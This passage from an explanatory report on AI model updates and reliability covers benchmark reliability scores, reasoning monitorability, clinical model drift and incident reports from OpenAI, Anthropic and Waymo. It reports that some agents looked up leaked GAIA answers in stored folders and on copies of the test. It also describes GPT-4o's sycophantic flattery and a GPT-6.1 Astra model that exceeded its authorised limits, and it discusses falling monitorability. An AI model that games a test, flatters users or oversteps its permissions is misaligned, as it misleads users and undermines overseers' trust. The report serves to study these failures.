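| Consistency of outcome | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Consistency of kinds of action | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Consistency of order of actions | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Consistency of resources used | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
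| Calibration | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Robustness to tool failures | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Robustness to reworded instructions | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Compliance with rules | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

In the table, GPT-5.5 does better than GPT-5.2 on GAIA, although the group's summary reports no improvement. The group tested GPT-5.2 twice, and the table omits the run with a "medium" setting, which presumably controls how much the model reasons. The summary probably refers to that run. If so, changing a setting affected reliability about as much as replacing the model did.

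Overall reliability is the average of the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. About 60% of its gain on GAIA came from better handling of tool failures, which cut GPT-5.2's accuracy by more than a third but did not affect GPT-5.5's. Outcome consistency rose only from 0.58 to 0.60, although accuracy almost doubled.

These consistency scores also give an estimate of how many flips to expect without an update. Correcting for the small number of runs lowers GPT-5.5's score from 0.60 to 0.50. The expected negative flip rate between two runs is a quarter of the difference between 1 and the corrected score, or about 12.5% of all tasks. The same calculation gives about 13% for GPT-5.2. If someone ran each model once on GAIA and counted the tasks that broke, many of those tasks could also have broken in a rerun of the same model.

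Whether reliability rose less than accuracy depends partly on the scale used to compare them. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scores 0.07 higher than this version of GPT-5.2 on reliability and 30 percentage points higher on accuracy. Each gain covers a little under half of the range across the 15 models, which runs from 0.69 to 0.85 for reliability and from 13% to 79% for accuracy. The claim that reliability lags is stronger for consistency of outcome, which hardly changed by any standard.

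The scores also depend partly on accuracy. An agent that succeeds on 95% of runs must score at least 0.81 for outcome consistency, because it has too few failures for many tasks to be unpredictable. At 50% accuracy, the minimum is 0. An agent that fails almost every run is also consistent. On GAIA, the least accurate model (13%) tied for the highest outcome consistency (0.84).

### Actions, costs and the size of the model

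Agents often choose similar actions on every run but carry them out in a different order. Rabanser and colleagues compare two runs by how often each kind of action occurs and by how many insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn one sequence into the other. A programming agent that edits a file, runs a test and reads the documentation in a different order each time gets a perfect score on the first measure and a lower one on the second. The final code may be equally good, but the agent's work is harder to review and undo.

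An agent's time, calls and spending also vary from run to run. The group divides the standard deviation of each by its average, and converts the result *v* into a score of e^(−*v*). GPT-5.5's score of 0.61 on GAIA corresponds to a typical variation of about 50% of the average, compared with about 17% on τ-bench. A company could find it hard to budget for an agent that varies by 50%, even if every run succeeded.

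Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The group suggests that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more from run to run. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models, but their accuracy had improved more than their reliability. On GAIA, an agent with 26% accuracy and another with 76% had the same overall reliability, 0.82. Few users would choose the less accurate agent, so the group recommends reporting reliability alongside accuracy, not instead of it.

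### Confidence in right and wrong answers

Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially the Claude family, so newer models' confidence is a better guide to their overall success rate. Whether it helps a user find the failures depends on discrimination, which the group measures as the probability that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. Discrimination has generally risen on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. The most accurate agent in the tracker, at 80% across the two tests, scores 0.54 for discrimination, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

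Some of the improvement in calibration may come from accuracy alone. Suppose an agent always reports 90% confidence. If it is right 60% of the time, its calibration error is 30 percentage points. If a new version is right 80% of the time and still always reports 90%, the error falls to 10 points, although the agent is no better at telling when it is wrong. GPT-5.5 may have improved on τ-bench in this way. The calibration errors were 27 points for GPT-5.2 and 11 for GPT-5.5. If both errors came entirely from overconfidence, which the group found in all the agents on this test, average confidence was about 88% for GPT-5.2 and about 91% for GPT-5.5, so the error fell because accuracy rose.

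Accuracy alone can't explain how well calibrated the agents were, because they also adjusted their confidence to the test. On GAIA, where GPT-5.2 was right only a third of the time, its average confidence was at most 52%. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model consistently underconfident on GAIA. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence, but users who took the model's ratings literally would check many correct answers.

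The overall predictability score is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. GPT-5.5 scored 0.844 on τ-bench. An agent with the same accuracy that claimed 79.5% confidence on every task would score 0.837, but its confidence would not help a user decide which results to check.

### Reworded instructions and broken rules

Most models now cope well with tool failures and changed formats of the kinds the group tested. They differ much more in how they handle reworded instructions, with scores on GAIA ranging from 0.66 to 1.00. The group finds it odd that agents can recover from a broken tool but do worse when an instruction is reworded without changing its meaning. It suggests that the structure of the task matters. An agent has only a few possible actions when a customer asks to cancel a flight, however the request is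 worded, while a slightly different reading of a research question can lead it to start a very different web search.

On GAIA, every model broke the rules in 2% of tasks or fewer, so the improvement in compliance comes from τ-bench. There the worst agent broke a rule in about 65% of tasks and the best in about 2%. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The most recent models broke rules much less often than the early ones, though GPT-5.5 broke a rule in slightly more tasks (6.4%) than GPT-5.2 (5.1%). With 26 tasks and five runs of each, that difference amounts to one or two runs and could easily be chance. GPT-5.5's violations had an average severity of 0.6, on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a severe one as 1.

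These safety results depend on GPT-4o's judgment, which may be unreliable. The group also tested only one set of supporting software for each benchmark, and notes that another could produce quite different reliability scores. Setting randomness to zero may make agents look more consistent than they are in practice, since some work better with randomness.

### Answers that the agents could look up

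Princeton HAL describes three ways for agents to get at GAIA's answers that the researchers found and addressed while preparing the final version. The file with each question also contained the correct answer. The software passed only the question to the agent, but the agent could open the folder where the file was stored, so the researchers removed the answer from the file. The names of folders containing attachments revealed that the questions came from GAIA, so they changed those too. Some agents also went to websites that host copies of the test, and the researchers blocked common ones.

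A leak like this could affect measured reliability as well as accuracy. An agent appears perfectly consistent if it finds the leaked answer on every run, and erratic if it finds it only on some. Blocking common websites may not remove the problem entirely, because answering GAIA's questions requires access to the web.

The researchers also repaired faults that had made the test harder than intended. Agents had failed every task with a certain type of spreadsheet because a software component was missing, and they had a function for reading files but none for writing them. The final scores differ from the preprint's because of the new formula, the closed leaks, these repairs and the newer models.

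The errors in τ-bench show how a faulty test can distort agents' scores. When the group compared the full set of 50 tasks with the 26 correct ones, agents were more accurate on the correct ones, and their predictability and safety scores almost always improved. An agent that solves a task and is sure of it looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, because an agent can give the same answer every time even when the key wrongly marks it as incorrect.

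### Reasons the Princeton group could be wrong

Rabanser and colleagues name three weaknesses in their own argument. One is that their choice of measures is partly subjective, although they settled on the list before running the experiments so that the results couldn't influence it.

Reliability may also stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, since a user might tolerate completely unpredictable failures if they happened in only 1% of tasks. The group replies that high-stakes autonomous work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and doubts that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level.

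Finally, reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. If the trend in the preprint continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in about three years. The group doesn't expect this, because it thinks each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be as hard as the last, so going from 99% to 99.9% would take about as much effort as going from 90% to 99%. The results so far aren't enough to tell which forecast is right. They also leave out the newest releases, including Claude Opus 4.8, which the group had not tested when it updated the tracker.

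### Longer tasks at the same success rate

A measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gives a more favourable picture of progress. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a range of tasks, then fits a curve that relates a model's success rate to that time. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed 80% of the time. The best value rose from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.1 hours in May.

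A model with a longer horizon succeeds more often on tasks of a fixed length, by an amount that depends on how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is a fifth of its 50% horizon. Raising the 80% horizon from 1.5 hours to 3 hours 6 minutes then increases its success rate on 1.5-hour tasks from 80% to about 88%, so it fails on about one in eight of them instead of one in five.

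The Princeton results are consistent with this. GPT-5.5 also failed about half as often as the older model on τ-bench. METR's measure can't show whether the remaining failures fall on the same tasks every time. If they did, users could learn which tasks to do themselves.

People who use an agent for a fixed job therefore have good reason to expect a newer model to fail less often, but less reason to expect it to give the same result twice or to warn them before it fails.

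### Larger and more instructable models

In an earlier study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap between capability and reliability. They compared models of different sizes from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, word puzzles, geography, science and reorganising information. Some of the models had received further training to follow instructions and satisfy users.

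The larger and more heavily trained models were more accurate overall, but Zhou and colleagues found no level of difficulty at which they could be trusted completely. They solved some problems that people find hard but failed some easy ones. Earlier models often avoided a question or gave no usable answer. Later ones usually gave a plausible answer, so a larger share of their failures were wrong answers that a user could mistake for right ones. People who checked the outputs often made that mistake. The wording of a question still affected the later models' answers, but less than before.

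The newest model in that study was GPT-4, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Later releases have improved on some of the same weaknesses. GPT-5.5's accuracy on τ-bench did not fall when the Princeton group reworded the instructions, and calibration is better than it was in early models. The clearest remaining weakness is that, on open-ended questions, newer models are still not dependably better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. This is also the weakness that matters most to a user who wants to avoid plausible mistakes.

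The two studies can't be combined into a single trend because they used different tasks and measures. Zhou and colleagues counted avoided questions separately, while the Princeton group counted any unsolved task as a failure and asked the agent how confident it was.

### Whether larger vision models are easier to interpret

Fewer researchers have followed interpretability across releases. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Roland Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) measured how well people could understand individual units in nine image networks. They showed participants pictures that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly. Participants then saw two new pictures and had to say which one would activate the unit more. This is easy when the unit responds to something people recognise, such as dog faces, but people who can't tell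 what it responds to are right only half the time.

In more than 130,000 responses, the researchers found no benefit to interpretability from larger networks or more training data. None of the modern networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, a design almost ten years old at the time, and the latest ones seemed harder. Image classifiers had become much more accurate in those years, but this had not made them easier to interpret.

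The test covers only one kind of interpretability, that of individual units. A network might represent dog faces by a combination of many units, none of which means much on its own. Researchers could still understand that network with a tool that finds these combinations, such as a sparse autoencoder, even if the individual units did badly on the test. The networks also differed in both design and size, so their scores can't show which change made the newer ones harder to interpret.

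### How informative written reasoning is

Many language models write out their reasoning, which offers another measure. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether models used this reasoning by cutting it short or inserting a mistake and checking whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer whatever its reasoning contains, the reasoning probably didn't produce that answer. Larger and more capable models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

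One likely explanation is that a capable model can answer many questions without writing out its steps. Suppose a small model needs written steps to add four numbers, while a large one can add them without any. Inserting a mistake in the steps will mislead the small model more often. On a much harder problem, the large model may need its written steps just as much. If inserted mistakes mislead newer models less often on a fixed set of questions, this could therefore mean only that the questions have become easy for them.

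Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, and some researchers now measure how well that reasoning can be monitored. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that most leading models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning did not noticeably reduce monitorability at the scale they studied.

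They also found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly. The smaller model's reasoning was easier to monitor, but it used more computing power in total. A developer who replaces a small model with a large one and shortens its reasoning to save money could therefore end up with a model that is harder to monitor and no more capable.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* that monitorability had fallen. This is evidence against the hope that reasoning would stay equally informative across releases, but it doesn't show that training taught the model to hide anything. Monitorability could also fall because a model is larger or needs fewer written steps to reach an answer. Separating these explanations would require training versions that differ in only one respect, which outside researchers can't do with a commercial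 model.

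## Updates to systems in use: field studies and incident reports

Researchers usually compare versions on a fixed set of tasks, but once a model is in use, the people it serves and the software around it change. A model can therefore get worse without any update, and an update can fail in ways that no test covered. Medicine has some of the longest records of this, because hospitals collect outcomes for years after a model is built.

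### Clinical models without updates

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes a study by Davis and colleagues of models that predict which hospital patients will develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. They trained several types of model, including a neural network, on patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003, then checked the models on patients admitted up to 2012.

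The models' discrimination stayed fairly stable. Throughout the period, they gave a patient who developed the injury a higher risk than one who did not about 75% of the time. But calibration got worse in every type of model, because the models increasingly overestimated the risk. The share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, while patients became older and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes.

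The same paper describes a larger error in EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers checked it on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the average estimate was 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the average estimate was 7.6%, so a surgeon who relied on it would have overstated patients' risk nearly threefold on average.

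*Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study of clinical AI systems in use, found the same pattern. Calibration deteriorated earlier and more than discrimination, so a hospital monitoring only discrimination would have had no warning. The deterioration was more closely associated with missing or late data than with changes in the patients. This doesn't prove that data problems were the cause, but a hospital should check its data supply before it retrains a model. If laboratory results have started to arrive late, repairing the data connection may help more than updating the model.

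### Recalibration and full refitting

The simplest way to update a risk model is to recalibrate it, which means correcting its outputs and leaving the rest alone. For a risk *p*, the log odds are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and the usual correction is

new log odds = *a* + *b* × old log odds.

The hospital estimates *a* and *b* from recent patients, or sets *b* to 1 and estimates only *a*. With *a* = −0.23 and *b* = 1, a risk of 7.7% becomes 6.2% and a risk of 30% becomes 25%. Full refitting re-estimates every weight in the model.

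Recalibration has an advantage for interpretability. In a model that adds up weighted inputs, it multiplies all the weights by the same number, *b*, so each input keeps its relative importance and most of what doctors have learned about the model remains true. If *b* is positive, the ranking of patients also stays the same.

An update that changes patients' predicted risks but not their ranking can still cause negative flips. Suppose a hospital closely monitors everyone whose predicted risk of kidney injury is above 28%. A patient whose predicted risk falls from 30% to 25% after the update loses this monitoring, which is a negative flip if she then develops kidney injury. A hospital that monitors the 50 patients with the highest risk would see no flips, because it would monitor the same patients after the update.

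*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that every updating strategy it tested was better overall than leaving the model unchanged. Refitting never did better than recalibration and often needed much more data to do as well, because it estimates more numbers. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* reached a similar result for patients hospitalized with COVID-19. Its system updated a model whenever the average gap between predicted and observed survival exceeded three percentage points. All the updating methods reduced this gap by about ten points, and the researchers chose recalibration because it needs fewer patients.

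Refitting a model on too little data can be worse than leaving it unchanged. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* tested updates to a score that identifies teenagers at risk. In each of four survey years, refitting the score on 250 new responses made it about four percentage points less likely to rank a teenager who had attempted suicide above one who hadn't. A typical sample of 250 contained only 19 to 27 attempts, which is very little information for estimating a whole set of weights.

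Updates don't always help, even when data are plentiful. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* followed a model of deaths from COVID-19 through several periods and found that no updating method was best in all of them. Refitting improved discrimination slightly in the first evaluation, from 0.92 to 0.93, but in the second, the refitted model scored 0.91 and the original 0.94. One Bayesian update, a method that combines the old estimates with new data, reduced discrimination to 0.76. In the last period, the original model had the best average calibration.

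Davis and colleagues later tried updating a model only when monitoring showed a need. According to *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, they followed a model of kidney injury after a heart procedure for six years and compared this approach with keeping the original model and with retraining it every year. The monitored model was better calibrated after only one retraining and two recalibrations. Frequent retraining is therefore a poor default for these models. A hospital does better to monitor calibration, correct the outputs when they drift, and retrain when that isn't enough.

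### Retraining on records the model has influenced

All these methods assume that the new records are accurate. George Adam and colleagues questioned this in *Hidden risks of machine learning applied to healthcare* (2020) and *Error amplification when updating deployed machine learning models* (2022). If a doctor accepts a model's wrong diagnosis and enters it in the patient's record, the next version learns from that diagnosis as if it were correct.

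Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients as having a disease, and doctors accept half of these false alarms. The records then show the disease for 5% of healthy patients. If the next version repeats those mistakes on similar patients and wrongly flags 10% of the others, its false alarm rate is 14.5%. After another update the rate is about 16.5%, and it eventually levels off at about 18%. If doctors accept 90% of the false alarms, it levels off at about 53%. A test based on the hospital's records would miss many of these false alarms, because the records contain the same mistakes.

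Successful treatment can cause errors in the opposite direction. If a model correctly warns of kidney injury and doctors prevent it, the record shows a high-risk patient who stayed well, and a retrained model may learn to rate such patients as low risk. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk made the same mistake about the effect of good care. Training on laboratory-confirmed diagnoses can reduce the first problem but not this one.

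*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studied the problem outside medicine, in image classification, image description and language modelling. It found that retraining a model on data that includes its own outputs can make it more useful but also amplify its biases. Models whose outputs resembled random samples from the data were often better calibrated and more stable.

Suppose women are cooking in 600 of 1,000 labelled pictures, and a model has to label another 1,000 in which the cook's face isn't visible. A model that always chooses the more likely answer labels every cook as a woman, which raises the share of women in the combined data to 80%. A model that chooses "woman" 60% of the time keeps the share at 60%, but it is right only 52% of the time, compared with 60% for the first model. A team that picks the more accurate model will therefore distort its future data.

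### Approving changes in advance

Frequent updates are awkward for medical regulators, who traditionally assess a fixed product. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with their original application. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that a manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new marketing application for each one. The FDA issued guidance on these plans in December 2024, which Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) describes as particularly useful for devices designed to evolve. The current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

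Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists three parts of a plan: the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. For software that looks for strokes in brain scans, the first part might allow yearly retraining on images from new types of scanner. The second might require a minimum detection rate for every type of scanner, old and new. The third would consider the effect on patients if the software improves on new scanners but gets worse on old ones. The manufacturer could also limit the share of previously detected strokes that a new version may miss.

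A plan like this suits recalibration, because the manufacturer can specify the formula in advance. It is less useful for unexpected effects. It also doesn't ensure that doctors understand what has changed, a problem that *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) calls update opacity. A doctor who knows only that the software has a new version doesn't know which of her habits to change.

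### The dispute over GPT-4

Companies that offer general-purpose language models usually update them without a plan approved by a regulator, and outsiders often have to work out what changed. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tried to do this by giving the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions. In the first version of their paper, they reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from almost perfect to almost zero, and that much less of its code ran as written. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

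Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of capability. All the numbers in the original test were prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried composite numbers, they found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", so neither could really tell primes from composites. Always answering "prime" scores 100% on a test made up only of primes, and always answering "composite" scores 0%, but both score 50% on a test with equal numbers of each.

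The code result had a similar explanation. The June version put formatting marks around its code so that a chat window would display it properly. The test tried to run the whole reply, marks included, and counted it as a failure even when the code was correct.

Chen and colleagues were right that the behaviour had changed, and the changes could do real damage. If a company's software ran GPT-4's replies directly as code, it would have stopped working. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection matters for the remedy, because the company could fix this by removing the formatting marks but couldn't restore a lost ability by editing the output. The same objection applies to the comparison of GPT-5 Mini's relevance judgements with its predecessor's.

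### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged anger or impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes to training, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

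Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together because their effects add up. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 1 point more than a flattering one, and each of three new rewards gives the flattering reply 0.4 points more. With any one of the new rewards, the honest reply still scores 0.6 points higher overall. With all three, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher, and training moves the model towards flattery.

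OpenAI tested the combined model. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison with the old version seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations required before release measured sycophancy. The user trial also relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that had helped cause the problem, so it was unlikely to reveal that the model pleased people too much.

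The only warning before release was a vague one from some expert testers, who said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on the report, considered it the biggest mistake (Willison, 2025).

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. That night, the company changed the prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since said it will add sycophancy tests, treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, and announce even minor updates.

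### Anthropic's three faults in summer 2025

A few months later, three faults in Anthropic's servers made its Claude models worse without any change to their weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the faults in unusual detail.

The first problem began on 5 August, when some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. At first, this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread requests across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Anthropic released a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out to all platforms two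 weeks later.

The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or parts of words) that should have been very unlikely. A person who asked a question in English might get a Thai word in the middle of the answer. Anthropic identified the problem and reversed the change on 2 September.

The third fault came from an attempt to repair an older one. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its system sometimes dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. Different parts of the calculation used different numerical precision, so they could rank different tokens as the most probable. In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the code to remove this mismatch and took out the workaround, which it thought was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens.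 Without the workaround, that method sometimes gave completely wrong results. Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, and later replaced the fast method with an exact one.

Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and had tried new versions on small groups first. It says these checks missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Too few requests were affected for a noisy test to detect the problem. If the 0.8% of requests that were misrouted failed 20 percentage points more often than others, overall success would fall by only 0.16 points, while chance alone typically shifts the score on a 1,000-question test by about one point. A test whose requests never reached the faulty servers would show no fall.

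Users noticed the problems first, but they described different symptoms on different platforms, and Anthropic initially couldn't distinguish their reports from ordinary complaints. Privacy rules also limited its engineers' access to the conversations. The company didn't immediately connect the surge in complaints on 29 August with that day's routine change. It has since developed more sensitive tests, which it planned to run continuously on the servers that customers use.

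### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic had similar problems again in March and April 2026, this time in the software around its models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models and its service for outside developers were unaffected. The symptoms varied with when people used Claude Code and which features they relied on.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the first change was deliberate. On 4 March, the company reduced the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In its tests, medium reasoning had produced slightly worse results much faster. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April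 it reversed the decision. The tests had measured the loss correctly in this case, but the company had misjudged how much users would mind.

The second change, which Anthropic released on 26 March, was meant to make resuming a conversation after an hour's break cheaper by deleting Claude's old reasoning once. A programming error made the software delete it again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits, so it became forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic fixed the error on 10 April.

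This error passed human and automated code review as well as several kinds of test. It appeared only in conversations that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic later had its own models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the error when it had access to all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. In this case, an updated model was better at finding an error that another update had introduced.

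The third change was a prompt instruction that limited text between actions to 25 words and most final replies to 100 words, added because Opus 4.7 tends to write at length. Anthropic released the model with this limit on 16 April, after several weeks of tests had shown no loss of quality. After complaints, the company ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April. Some of the 3% could be chance, because the company gives no margin of error and reports only one test with a drop, but it was reasonable to remove an instruction that affected two models in the same direction.

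Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt. It will release changes more gradually when they might reduce quality, and more of its staff will use the public version. Willison (2026) stressed that the models themselves did not cause the problems.

### Model changes, software changes and rollback

The table shows how long each of these problems lasted.

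| Update | What changed | Released | Reversed or corrected | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Model weights | 24 April 2025 | 28–29 April | About 5 |
| Misrouted requests | Server software | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September | 30 |
| Unlikely tokens | Server software | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Dropped tokens | Server software | 25–26 August 2025 | 4 and 12 September | 9 to 18 |
| Less reasoning by default | Product setting | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
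| Deleted reasoning | Product software | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Word limits | Prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

Only the first of these updates changed a model's weights. A customer who had tested Sonnet 4 and kept using it under the same name still got worse answers in August 2025. Researchers who study a network's internal parts would not have found the cause, because the network had not changed. To catch such faults, a company has to test the whole system as users receive it.

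The table also shows that a company can roll back an update quickly if it knows which change to undo. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o before it fully understood what had gone wrong with the new one. Anthropic took longer when several faults overlapped, because it had to find out which change had caused which complaint. Releasing one change at a time would make this easier but would also slow down improvements.

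A rollback is also an update and can cause regressions. When OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o, people who had benefited from the new version's other improvements lost them. OpenAI's temporary change to the prompt was less drastic, but Anthropic's word limits show that a short instruction can also have unexpected effects.

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. In 2025, OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. The 2026 decision shows that testing can stop an update, but it doesn't establish that this update was a regression. It would be one only if the earlier GPT-6 Astra had respected its limits in the same situations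 where the new model didn't.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

Updates to self-driving cars are easier for outsiders to follow because companies must report safety defects to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In December 2025, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because some had driven past school buses stopped for children. American drivers must normally wait while a school bus's red lights are flashing and its stop sign is extended.

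NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, traces the fault to a software release of 20 August. Waymo's cars had long had a feature that moves them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Both the feature and the change had a sensible purpose, and the feature had not caused this behaviour before. A change elsewhere similarly exposed Anthropic's hidden token fault.

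Most of the fleet had the release by mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers found the cause that month and installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 police citations related to the fault and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports Waymo's claim that the correction made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

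Schools in Austin, Texas, disagreed that the problem was over. They had documented 19 violations by late November, when Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had corrected the software. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the schools' lawyer pointed out that five of the violations came after Waymo reassured the schools about its updates in a letter of 5 November. These five don't prove that the correction failed, because Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November.

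Later cases show more clearly that violations continued after the first correction. By mid-January 2026, the schools had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, confirmed one on 12 January and mentions another two days later.

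The violations may not all have had the same cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary account of the 12 January case, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped. The software correction could have worked as intended and still not prevented this violation, because the system also relied on the worker's answer.

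Some violations may also be older than the release that Waymo blamed. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that schools in Atlanta counted nine violations since May 2025. If any of them happened before the cars received the August software, that release can't have caused them, and undoing its effects would not be enough.

NHTSA has since opened a second investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall solved the problem. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the regulator as saying that most of the incidents happened after the correction date. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging,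 but violations don't always lead to citations, and the first case Waymo recorded did not lead to one.

### Incidents without a rate

These incidents show that updates cause regressions in widely used systems, and how, but not how often. Estimating the rate would require counting all updates, including those that went well and those whose damage nobody noticed. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before its report and withdrew one, but the others may also have caused regressions. Case-by-case comparisons of language models have found negative flips even in updates that raised accuracy, and most of those flips would never lead to a public report.

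Waymo's figures have the same gap. The company told a local television station that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the United States, but the best-documented violations come from Austin, where cameras on the buses record them. Dividing the Austin violations by the national encounters would not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many violations happened near buses without cameras.
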